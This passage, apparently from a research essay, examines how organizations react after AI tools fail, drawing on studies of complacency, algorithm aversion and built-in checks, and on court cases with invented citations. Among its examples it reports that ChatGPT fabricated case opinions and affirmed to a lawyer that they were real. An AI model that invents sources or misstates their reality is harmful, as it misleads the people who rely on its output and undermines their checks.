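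Liu and Triantis's model assumes that caution erodes, and they did not fit its equations to data, so it can show what would follow if caution fades but not whether it does. *Oscillations in Organizational Attention* (2026) makes a different assumption and still gets a cycle. Its simulated organization favors whichever of two goals is further below its target, and because investment takes time to produce results, resources swing back and forth even without an accident. The swings disappear when progress on each goal helps the other, as might happen if checking an AI tool's citations also turned up better cases. However, the paper leaves goals whose results depend on rare random events for future work, and avoiding a visible failure is such a goal.

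### Complacency in the person who checks

The changes described so far happen in organizations over months or years, but automation complacency can weaken one reviewer's checking much sooner. Suppose an AI tool gets 0.33% of citations wrong and a lawyer checks 20 a day. The lawyer will encounter an error about once every 15 working days. On the other days, checking finds nothing, while other tasks need the same time.

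*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on this effect and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for people's attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not overcome it. The flight-simulation study described earlier fits this account, since its participants also had several tasks to do at once.

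Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own judgment. Automation bias produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's bad advice. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. This suggests that the usual response to a visible failure, a training course and a warning memo, will not work well. Sullivan & Cromwell's mandatory training, for example, did not prevent its errors. The finding about competing tasks is more encouraging, because it suggests that a reviewer with no other work at the time would stay more alert.

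### Drug companies and users of AI

Drug companies are an imperfect stand-in for organizations that use automated tools. They make the products that fail, so they resemble the developer of an AI system more than the hospital or law firm that buys it. A developer can repair a faulty product, but a buyer can often do little except check it or stop using it. The same causes of fading caution still apply to buyers, who also have deadlines, departing staff and critics who lose interest. The drug study makes it plausible that buyers' caution fades too, but it can't be used to estimate how quickly.

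The measures are also indirect. A company may run a large trial because a regulator demands one, and the count falls when the trial ends, even if the company is just as careful as before. Companies also ran extra trials of their other products, which partly answers this objection, because a regulator with doubts about one drug has less reason to demand trials of the rest. But a company that withdraws a drug also loses revenue, which could reduce its patent applications without any change in priorities. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at safety and innovation, but trials and patents may draw on the same research budget.

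Less checking may also be the right response to a run of good results, as the break-even calculation showed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* argues more generally that companies lose some knowledge by accident but also need to discard some on purpose, because old knowledge can trap them in the past. A checklist written for a version of a tool that no longer exists is a good candidate for discarding. Whether a reduction in checking is sensible or a case of forgetting depends on the reason for it. A firm that relaxes because of evidence should tighten up again when the vendor releases a new model or errors become more serious. The firm has forgotten if checking instead drops because the partner who introduced it retires, while the tool and the stakes stay the same.

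### How to recognize fading caution

If this view is right, checking should peak soon after a visible failure, decline while nothing goes wrong, and jump again after the next failure. The timing of the decline could reveal its cause. Suppose two firms each have a visible tool failure in the same month, but one uses its tool 100 times a day and the other once a week. Complacency builds up with every clean result, so it should make the heavy user relax first. Staff turnover and fading press attention depend on how much time has passed, so they should affect both firms at about the same time.

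If this view is right, failures should also recur at organizations that had already reformed. Law firms caught twice with invented citations would support the view only if they tightened their checks after the first case and then let them slip, because a firm that changed nothing had no added caution that could fade. Strong evidence against the view would be checks that stayed at their new level through several years without a failure, while staff turned over and the tool and the stakes stayed the same.

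## The view that people overreact to a machine's mistake

An organization can also respond to a failure by dropping a tool it should have kept. Suppose a tool has made 5 errors in 100 uses, and the staff who would otherwise do the work get 8% of it wrong. One more failure brings the tool to 6 errors in 101 uses, or 5.9%, so it is still the better choice. It would take four failures in a row to push its error rate above 8%, so a firm that drops the tool after one can expect more mistakes than before.

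Algorithm aversion is the tendency to overreact to an algorithm's mistakes. The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which people watched an algorithm outperform a human and then bet on the human.

### Betting against the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read the applications of real former students, with details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

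Three of the four groups of participants first went through 15 practice cases and learned the student's true percentile after each one. One group saw the model's predictions, one made its own, and one did both. All participants then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on the model's predictions or their own, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten.

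A later experiment with 1,036 people used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Here people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* for the student task and *Reproducing the original findings* for the airline task, give the number of people who chose the model:

| What participants saw in practice | Chose the model, student task | Chose the model, airline task |
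|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Only their own predictions | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Only the model's predictions | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

With the groups combined, seeing the model's results cut the share of participants who chose it from 64% to 24% in the student task and from 57% to 43% in the airline task. Seeing their own errors did not make participants less willing to rely on their own predictions. In the student task, their own predictions would have earned them an average bonus of $1.38, 22% less than the $1.78 they would have earned using the model's. In the airline task, the averages were 30 cents for their own predictions and 49 cents for the model's.

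Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison. Pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions.

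Some of the loss of trust was justified, because people had expected too much of the model. In the airline task, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually ranked six. People who had seen its predictions expected about 15, so their trust was better calibrated, even though they made worse decisions about whether to rely on it. They also overrated their own forecasts. Even after practice, they expected to rank eight or nine states exactly right, but people actually managed about two.

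These participants, however, saw a student model that missed by about 23 percentiles on average, not one conspicuous failure in an otherwise good record. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react when they learn that a tool is mediocre than of how they react to a rare error that makes the news.

### A little control brings people back

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people accept an imperfect model much more readily if they can change its output. They told 288 participants that a model for predicting high school students' math results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change its predictions, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles.

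The amount of control people had over the model's predictions hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its predictions. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust them by ten or five percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust them by only two. People who could adjust the predictions also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, participants first made a round of predictions and received feedback. Those who could adjust the model in that round were more likely to choose an algorithm for the next one.

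Many workplace tools already offer this kind of control. Lawyers can edit a chatbot's draft, and doctors can dismiss an alert, so people may be less averse to these tools than to a forecast they can't change. But people can adjust output without verifying it. A lawyer who rewrites a paragraph may feel in control of it without having opened the case it cites.

### People often prefer algorithms until they see them err

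If people simply disliked machines, they would avoid algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite by giving people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then learned that an algorithm, or a group of other people, had estimated 163 pounds, and they guessed again. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved:

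weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average was 0.45 for advice labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for advice labeled as other people's. Participants also relied more on advice labeled as an algorithm's when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs and whether two strangers would find each other attractive.

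Logg and colleagues then reran the airline task without any practice. This time 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another participant, and 66% bet on it over themselves.

The main difference between the two sets of experiments is that Logg and colleagues never showed participants the algorithm's accuracy before they decided. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had not seen the model perform chose it too. The measures also differ, since a person can move partway toward a piece of advice, but the people betting on student predictions had to accept or reject all ten. Together, the results suggest that people start out fairly willing to rely on an algorithm and become less willing once they see its errors. Logg and colleagues do cite an exception, a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after it had erred.

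Some people are unwilling to rely on an algorithm even before they see it fail. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when they made a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. A firm full of experienced professionals may rely less on a tool to begin with, so its reliance may have less room to fall after a failure.

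### How trust moves from one answer to the next

The people who bet against the model chose only once, right after practice, so nobody knows whether they would have returned to it. Experiments that measure trust repeatedly can show recovery. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the classic one, published by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant over three days, with ten training trials and 50 experimental ones. They could control its two pumps and heater by hand or leave them on automatic. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

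In Lee and Moray's model, trust on each trial depends on the plant's output, any fault and trust on the previous trial, so it recovers gradually, as described earlier. A 2021 replication of a related pasteurizer study by Muir and Moray did not reproduce the original patterns, according to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. This gives some reason for caution about simulated plants.

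Yang and colleagues ran their own experiment with 75 people and far more failures. Participants studied 150 pictures and then took 40 memory tests. In each test, they chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

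Correct recommendations raised trust by between 1.2 and 1.9 points on average. Wrong ones lowered it by 5.0 points when a participant gave up a right answer to follow the aid, but by only 3.7 when the participant ignored the aid and stayed right. If these amounts were constant, two to five correct recommendations would restore the trust lost after one failure. Despite frequent failures, trust was still higher for more reliable aids. After 40 tests, it averaged 57 for the least reliable aid, 74 for the middle one and 82 for the best.

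A wrong recommendation moved trust nearly three times as far as a correct one, but this is not necessarily an overreaction. If a tool has been right 8 times out of 10, another success raises its success rate from 80% to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 73%. The failure should therefore change trust about four times as much as the success, because failures are rarer.

The effect of the final outcome on trust is harder to defend, since the aid made the same mistake either way. People may have followed the aid when they trusted it most, which would explain part of the effect because their trust had more room to drop. But if outcomes do sway people, an invented citation will reduce trust in an AI tool more if a judge finds it than if a colleague does. The judge's reaction may justify more checking, but it isn't evidence that the tool is wrong more often.

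Participants' trust could recover because they saw the aid's answer even when they ignored it, whereas a firm that has abandoned its tool no longer sees its answers.

### Errors by language models

Recent experiments with generative AI mostly find weaker reactions. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured how much people would bid to use an AI tool after it had made one, three or five errors. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so users valued the tool 22% less after five errors than after one. Errors on easy tasks did not lower the bids more than errors on hard ones, though they might seem more alarming.

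The strongest evidence against this view comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). A language model that kept giving bad advice persuaded participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. A model that had been wrong in the last four trials was just as persuasive as one that had been right. The rate fell only when participants were already very confident and also received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. It was then 21%, which was not clearly above chance. This resembles the earlier finding that drivers gave up a faulty navigation aid more readily in a city they knew.

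Even when people say they trust a model less, they may use it as before. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets the claims in a language model's answers against the evidence for them. The interface lowered 26 participants' stated trust in the model but had no statistically clear effect on their reliance, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest drop. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one. None of these four studies tested clinicians, whose training might make them quicker to reject a diagnostic tool.

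How hard it is to go without the tool may explain part of the difference from the older experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants enter their own predictions whichever option they chose, so rejecting the model took no extra work. Someone who asks a chatbot a question they can't answer themselves has much less to fall back on when it proves unreliable.

### From one person's choice to an organization's

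Giving up a tool usually creates a lot of work for an organization. A bank that stopped using credit scores would need staff to judge each borrower by hand. Employees often can't choose whether to keep a tool, because someone else bought it and built it into the systems they use. Hospitals, for example, kept using sepsis alerts that outside researchers had criticized. An employee who loses trust in such a tool can still ignore its output, so records of which tools an organization has installed may not show a fall in reliance.

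Other features of organizations could make the overreaction worse. Laboratory participants saw every prediction, whereas a senior manager may hear about a tool only when it fails. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A manager who expects to be blamed in this way may prefer a human process that makes more errors to an automated one that is harder to defend.

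Surveys show that many organizations neglect useful algorithms, but they don't show that past failures are the reason. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer forecasting errors, but they may also have been better run in other ways. The other firms may never have tried an algorithm, and so never seen one fail.

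The experiments are also short. The student prediction task took about 20 minutes and the memory experiment about half an hour, while an organization may need months to cancel a contract or approve a replacement. By then, the anger at the failure may have passed. But a ban can outlast the feelings that led to it, because somebody has to propose lifting it.

### What should happen to use of the tool

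If this view is right, use of a tool should fall after a visible failure, even on tasks where the tool still beats the alternative. It should fall further than it would for a human expert who made the same mistake. The drop should be largest where the failure had a bad outcome, where staff are confident they can do the work themselves, and where they can't adjust the tool's output.

A fall in use after a failure would not by itself show that people overreact, because abandoning a tool is sometimes the right response. A test has to compare error rates with and without the tool, and few organizations measure how often their own people are wrong. The view would be less plausible if use stayed level or kept growing after well-publicized failures, even where staff were free to stop using the tool and had a practical alternative.

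## The view that change lasts only when it is built into rules and software

Another view is that the lesson of a failure lasts only if it is turned into a built-in check, and that people's opinions of the tool hardly matter. The earlier views all depend on whether people remember a failure, tire of checking or lose faith in the tool. A check is built in when software, a rule or an outside party enforces it, so that work cannot properly go ahead without it. Suppose a law firm's filing system rejects any brief until it has matched every citation to a real case. A partner who trusts the AI tool completely will then file no more invented cases than an associate who distrusts it.

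### How organizations remember

The theory behind this view comes from *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review that extends the theory of routines and aspiration levels March had developed with Cyert. Levitt and March observe that people in organizations rarely calculate the consequences of each action and instead match a procedure to the situation. They argue that an experience therefore changes what an organization does later only if it changes the organization's routines, a term they use broadly to cover rules, forms, technologies, shared beliefs and culture.

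Lessons that exist only in people's memories are lost when those people leave, but a routine can survive a lot of staff turnover. An example is the firm described earlier, where a second lawyer opens every cited case.

Levitt and March report that organizations have trouble passing on routines when many newcomers arrive at once, when offices are far apart, or when new members also belong to a well-organized profession with its own norms. The last condition applies to most law firms and hospitals. People also recall routines more easily when they use them often and have used them recently. Staff are therefore more likely to remember a check that every brief must pass than a plan for handling AI tool failures, which they may not have read in years.

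None of this proves that only built-in checks last. Levitt and March also count apprenticeships and office stories as organizational memory, and their example of successful transmission is how police forces teach recruits to behave like police officers. Supporting the stronger claim, that only built-in checks last, would require evidence that checks work worse when they depend on people, and most of that evidence comes from safety engineering.

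### Why a warning ranks below a barrier

Safety engineers rank protective measures by how well they generally work. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, lists five levels. Applied to an AI tool that invents citations, the first four might look like this:

- Elimination: the firm stops using generative AI to find cases.
- Substitution: lawyers search a database of real cases instead.
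- Engineering controls: software blocks a brief that contains a citation it cannot match.
- Administrative controls: the firm trains its lawyers, warns them and writes a policy.

Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and hard hats, comes last and has no obvious counterpart here.

Measures in the top three levels need little effort from workers once they are in place. Training and warnings need continued effort from workers and supervisors, even when they are busy. According to CDC, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, prevent users from tampering with them and do not make the work harder. People have a reason to bypass a check that slows them down.

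A software check that always runs can catch more errors than a more accurate human check that is often skipped. Suppose an AI tool gets 100 of 10,000 citations wrong. A lawyer who reads the cited case catches 95% of errors, and a software check catches 80%. If the software checks every citation, 20 errors get through. If a written rule requires lawyers to read the cases but they do so only half the time, more than 50 get through. The lawyers catch more errors than the software only if they check more than 84% of the citations.

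Hospitals have a version of the ranking that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001. IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide to investigating accidents in health care, classes training, warnings and new policies as weaker actions, which are unlikely to produce lasting improvement on their own. It classes computer alerts as intermediate. Having one person review another's dosage calculation counts as weaker, but having two nurses calculate the dose independently counts as intermediate. By that standard, a second lawyer who skims a colleague's citations adds less than one who looks up the cases independently.

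The ranking has good support in workplace safety. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. Safety training alone was ineffective. Laws and their enforcement also helped, but less than engineering, so a rule may be a weaker kind of built-in check than a machine guard. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality. A guard's task is also easier than a citation checker's, because a guard can keep a hand away from a blade without detecting a mistake.

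Organizations seldom choose the strongest measures after a failure. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* examined 300 investigations in health care and rated only 6% of the classified recommendations as strong. About 80% of the investigations produced no strong recommendation. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of other such research, found that fewer than 7% of recommendations were strong. If lessons last only when they are built into checks, most of the changes recommended in these investigations will not last.

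### A car that will not start

In engineering, a forcing function is a mechanism that prevents the wrong action or pauses the work until someone takes the right one. An alcohol ignition interlock, for example, is a dashboard breathalyzer that keeps the car from starting if the driver's reading is too high. Courts and licensing agencies use interlocks for people with drunk-driving convictions, often in exchange for a shorter license suspension.

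*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies of interlock programs. In the only randomized trial, drivers assigned to a program had 64% fewer re-arrests for drunk driving than the comparison group while the devices were in their cars. The uncertainty is wide, from 37% to 79%, but the effect is large given that about a third of the drivers assigned to the program never installed a device. After the devices were removed, the program group did no better than the comparison group.

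Nine other studies found the same pattern. The median risk of re-arrest was 75% lower with an interlock and 7% lower after its removal. Drivers typically kept the device for 7.5 months after a first offense and 18 months after repeat offenses, which should have been long enough to form a habit. Yet most of the benefit disappeared once the device was removed, as one would expect if it had blocked the behavior without changing the driver.

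Interlocks also show that a strong check can have little overall effect when few people use it. Usually fewer than 10% of eligible offenders joined a program. Some avoided it by claiming to have no car, and could then drive someone else's. Requiring interlocks for more offenders seems to help. *Motor Vehicle Safety* cites a comparison of US states in which laws covering every convicted drunk driver were associated with 26% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes, and laws covering only repeat offenders with 9% fewer.

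Interlocks also had a side effect in Quebec, where drivers who had them were in more than twice as many crashes of all kinds as drivers with suspended licenses, probably because they drove more. A firm with a citation checker might similarly give its AI tool more work, including work whose errors the checker cannot detect.

### Rules for show

An organization can adopt a written rule without changing its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations adopt many procedures because courts, clients and the public expect them, whether or not they improve the work. These procedures make an organization look responsible and help it avoid claims of negligence. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and following them closely can make work less efficient. Organizations resolve this conflict by keeping the rule without making daily work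 conform to it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

Decoupling survives because few people check whether the work follows the rules. Managers leave the work to professionals and assume that everyone acts in good faith, since an inspection might expose the gap. Outsiders often assume that the formal procedure is followed. Sullivan & Cromwell's rule that lawyers must check every AI-generated citation could be an example, but the firm may also have meant the rule seriously and a rushed team ignored it, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupling does harm overall, though they suggest that people may sometimes do better work when managers assume good faith than when they inspect.

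Bringing in an auditor may only add more paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power described the spread of auditing since the early 1980s and argued that much of it is a ritual of verification, in which auditors examine an organization's systems of control and give reassurance, often without examining the work itself. An auditor could confirm that every brief has a signed checklist without reading any of the cited cases. Power's *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) accepts that auditing can also add value. Dyreborg and colleagues found too little evidence to determine how well audits and certification work in workplace safety.

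There are also good reasons not to rank checks too strictly. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, studied 42 safety measures that clinical teams planned at four UK hospitals. Under the hierarchy, 35 of them would count as weak, including staff training and a trolley stocked with equipment for treating sepsis. Liberati and colleagues object that the hierarchy is based on the type of measure, without regard to how good the measure is or whether it fits the problem. If lawyers file invented cases because they do not know that chatbots make them up, a short training session may be what they need. It would help much less if they already know but are short of time.

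### How built-in checks fail

People find ways around checks. Early interlocks were easy to fool, so manufacturers added random retests while the engine runs and a test that requires the driver to hum while blowing, which an untrained friend would fail. The programs also typically require an inspection for tampering about once a month. Office software is usually easier to bypass. A lawyer can ask a manager for an exception or prepare the brief outside the system, so the firm still relies on someone noticing the bypass.

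A check can also become less effective even when it works as designed. Suppose the software in the earlier example catches all 80 invented cases and misses 20 real ones that the AI tool describes wrongly. A new version of the tool invents only 10 cases but misdescribes 50. Total errors fall from 100 to 60, but the number that get past the check rises from 20 to 50. The firm could still fail to replace the check because of what Levitt and March call a "competency trap," in which people become skilled at an inferior procedure and never gain enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile.

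The organization can also repeal the check. Levitt and March write that routines preserve the lessons of the past "but not the history", so a new manager may see the burden of a check without knowing why it exists. If the check works, there are no recent failures to explain it. The people responsible for a rule tend to defend it, sometimes too zealously, so repeal is not inevitable. A log of blocked errors would help them, like the record an interlock keeps of each failed attempt to start the car. But if the check is removed, the interlock results suggest that errors will return quickly, because people have not learned to avoid them without it.

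Building in a check therefore moves the problem of fading caution from everyone who uses the tool to the few people who can loosen the check, update it or switch it off.

### What this view predicts

If this view is right, a failure should become rarer or smaller for as long as something enforces a check against it. A market-wide trading halt, for example, can limit the damage from a faulty algorithm even if it doesn't stop the algorithm from going wrong. The failure should recur at about the old rate per use if the organization has only written a policy, unless the tool itself improves. Court rules that require lawyers to certify their citations fall between an enforced check and a written policy, because a lawyer can sign without checking.

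A simple comparison of organizations with and without built-in checks could mislead, because careful organizations may be more likely to install them. The interlock studies had the same problem, since drivers who got the devices tended to be older and, in some studies, to have higher incomes. The randomized trial and the return of re-arrests after removal made it less likely that such differences explained the results. For automated tools, the most persuasive evidence would likewise be a failure that becomes rare under a check and returns when the check is removed. It would weaken the view if failures fell just as far at organizations with only a written policy, or continued at the same rate under an enforced check designed to stop them.

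### Where the four views part

The four views give different answers to five questions about what happens after a visible failure:

| Question | Lasting lessons | Fading caution | Overreaction | Built-in checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do other organizations' failures teach? | Yes, and the lesson lasts | Yes, for a while | They may scare people off a useful tool | Only if they lead to a check that everyone must use |
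| Does an organization's own failure prevent a second? | Usually, for years | Until caution fades | Yes, but mainly because people use the tool less | Only if the organization installs a check |
| Does testing of the tool increase? | Yes, and it stays higher | Yes, then it declines | Not much, because people drop the tool without comparing it with the alternative | Only where someone requires it |
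| Do mandatory controls hold? | Yes, and so do voluntary ones | They loosen as other goals regain priority | They may hold even after they stop being useful | Yes, while someone enforces and updates them |
| Does caution outlast good times? | Yes | No | Avoidance can, because people no longer see the tool do well | People relax, but the check still runs |

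## Whether one lawyer's failure changes the rest of the profession

Invented court cases are a good test of whether firms learn from one another's failures. The first famous example dates from 2023, and any lawyer can avoid the same mistake by looking up each case before filing. If firms do learn this way, lawyers should by now be filing fewer invented cases for every brief they draft with AI.

### Mata v. Avianca

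In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers at the New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman used ChatGPT to find precedents for opposing the airline's motion to dismiss. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions about such errors. The Criterion AI reports that one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered yes. In terms of the break-even rule, this check took almost no effort but had almost no chance of catching an error. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

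On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept defending those opinions after others had raised doubts.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the case at the time and expected the story to spread widely enough to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) said he had "naively assumed" this.

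### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his worldwide total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. His page listed 1,352 in April 2026 and 1,455 on May 17. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, reported 2,184 as of October 10. The newest total is 2,334, from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an ABA Journal profile of Charlotin published on November 23.

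Most of these decisions provide little evidence about the legal profession. Vaquill downloaded the data and found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves. Another 587 involved a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 up to October 10, and one without a date.

Many entries do not involve a penalty. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Of 50 decisions Charlotin listed from January 9 to 23, 2026, 21 ended in a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers.

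The rise may now be over, but the recent counts may be incomplete because Charlotin often finds decisions months late. Robert reports 462 decisions worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of the profile. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Subtracting the 2026 decisions from his total leaves 944 from earlier years, but he had found only about 712 of those by the end of 2025. He therefore added roughly a quarter of them later. If he finds another 86 from the third quarter of 2026, that quarter will match the first.

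### More use, more detection or less checking

The number of recorded decisions depends on three quantities multiplied together:

recorded decisions = filings drafted with AI × chance that a false citation gets past the filer × chance that the error ends up in the database

Learning from *Mata* would reduce the second quantity, which also depends on how often the tool is wrong. An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision.

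Surveys give a rough idea of how AI use grew. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from early 2024 in which 35% of 384 law firms worked with at least one generative AI provider. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a March 2025 Law360 survey in which 54% of lawyers at US private firms used generative AI at work. The comparison is imprecise because one survey counted firms and the other counted lawyers. If the two figures are compared directly, adoption grew about 1.5-fold, while recorded US lawyer cases grew nearly 15-fold, from 14 to 207. Even a rise in adoption from 35% to 100% would be less than a threefold increase.

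New users therefore can't explain most of the rise. The remaining increase, about 9.6-fold, must come from more AI-drafted filings per user, better detection or more errors getting past lawyers. Nobody has measured how much the first two grew, but modest differences in the assumptions reverse the conclusion:

| If AI-drafted filings per user grew | and the chance of an error being recorded grew | then errors getting past lawyers, per filing, |
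|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2-fold | rose 2.4-fold |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | stayed about the same |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | fell by 40% |

The increase in 2026 is easier to explain without any change in how carefully lawyers check AI output. At the pace up to October 10, the year would end with about 466 US lawyer cases, 2.25 times as many as in 2025. If the number of AI-drafted filings and the chance of detection each grew by 50%, together they would account for the whole increase.

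Detection almost certainly improved in 2025. Charlotin started collecting decisions that April, using referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so he had to look for the 2024 decisions after the fact. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert, but they still miss some errors. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a January 2026 case, the court warned a self-represented man but did not establish whether his brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin's citation-checking software found at least two.

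The problem looks tiny as a share of US court cases. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a company that sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Charlotin also told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The figure helps in judging how common the problem is in the courts, but many of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI, so it can't show how carefully lawyers who use AI check its output.

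Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found in a March 2026 working paper that self-represented federal cases have become more common since generative AI arrived, with more filings in each, according to a summary in the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina. Some of the growth in Charlotin's worldwide total is therefore probably due to an increase in the number of documents filed.

The adoption figures also count against the view that people overreact to a machine's mistake. ChatGPT was about seven months old when Castel ruled, and less than two years later more than half of private-firm lawyers were using generative AI. *Mata* may have deterred some lawyers, but it did not keep the profession as a whole from adopting these tools.

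### How often the tools are wrong

Companies that sell legal research tools have offered them as a safer alternative to ChatGPT. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of legal documents and a language model writes an answer based on the results. One Thomson Reuters executive said this cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues tested that claim by putting more than 200 legal questions to three legal research tools and GPT-4. They published their plan in advance and graded the answers by hand. The legal tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, so the rates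 cover more than invented cases. Westlaw's tool, for instance, made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

The tools have improved since then. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a newer comparison in which both the legal products and ChatGPT scored above the lawyers' baseline of 69%. ChatGPT also beat the average of the legal products on five types of question. But lawyers still get into trouble with legal products. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

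General chatbots did not improve steadily either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

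A small change in the hallucination rate per citation makes a big difference to a whole brief. Documents in this experiment averaged about 11 citations. If errors were independent, 13% of documents that length would contain at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate, and 53% would at the GPT-5.1 rate. The real shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster. Still, a lawyer who never checked citations would have filed far more bad briefs with the newer model without becoming any less careful. GPT-5.1 arrived too late to explain most of the 2025 cases, but it could have contributed to those in early 2026. The experiment tested no later models, so its results are compatible with Charlotin's explanation for the later decline.

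### Mostly small firms

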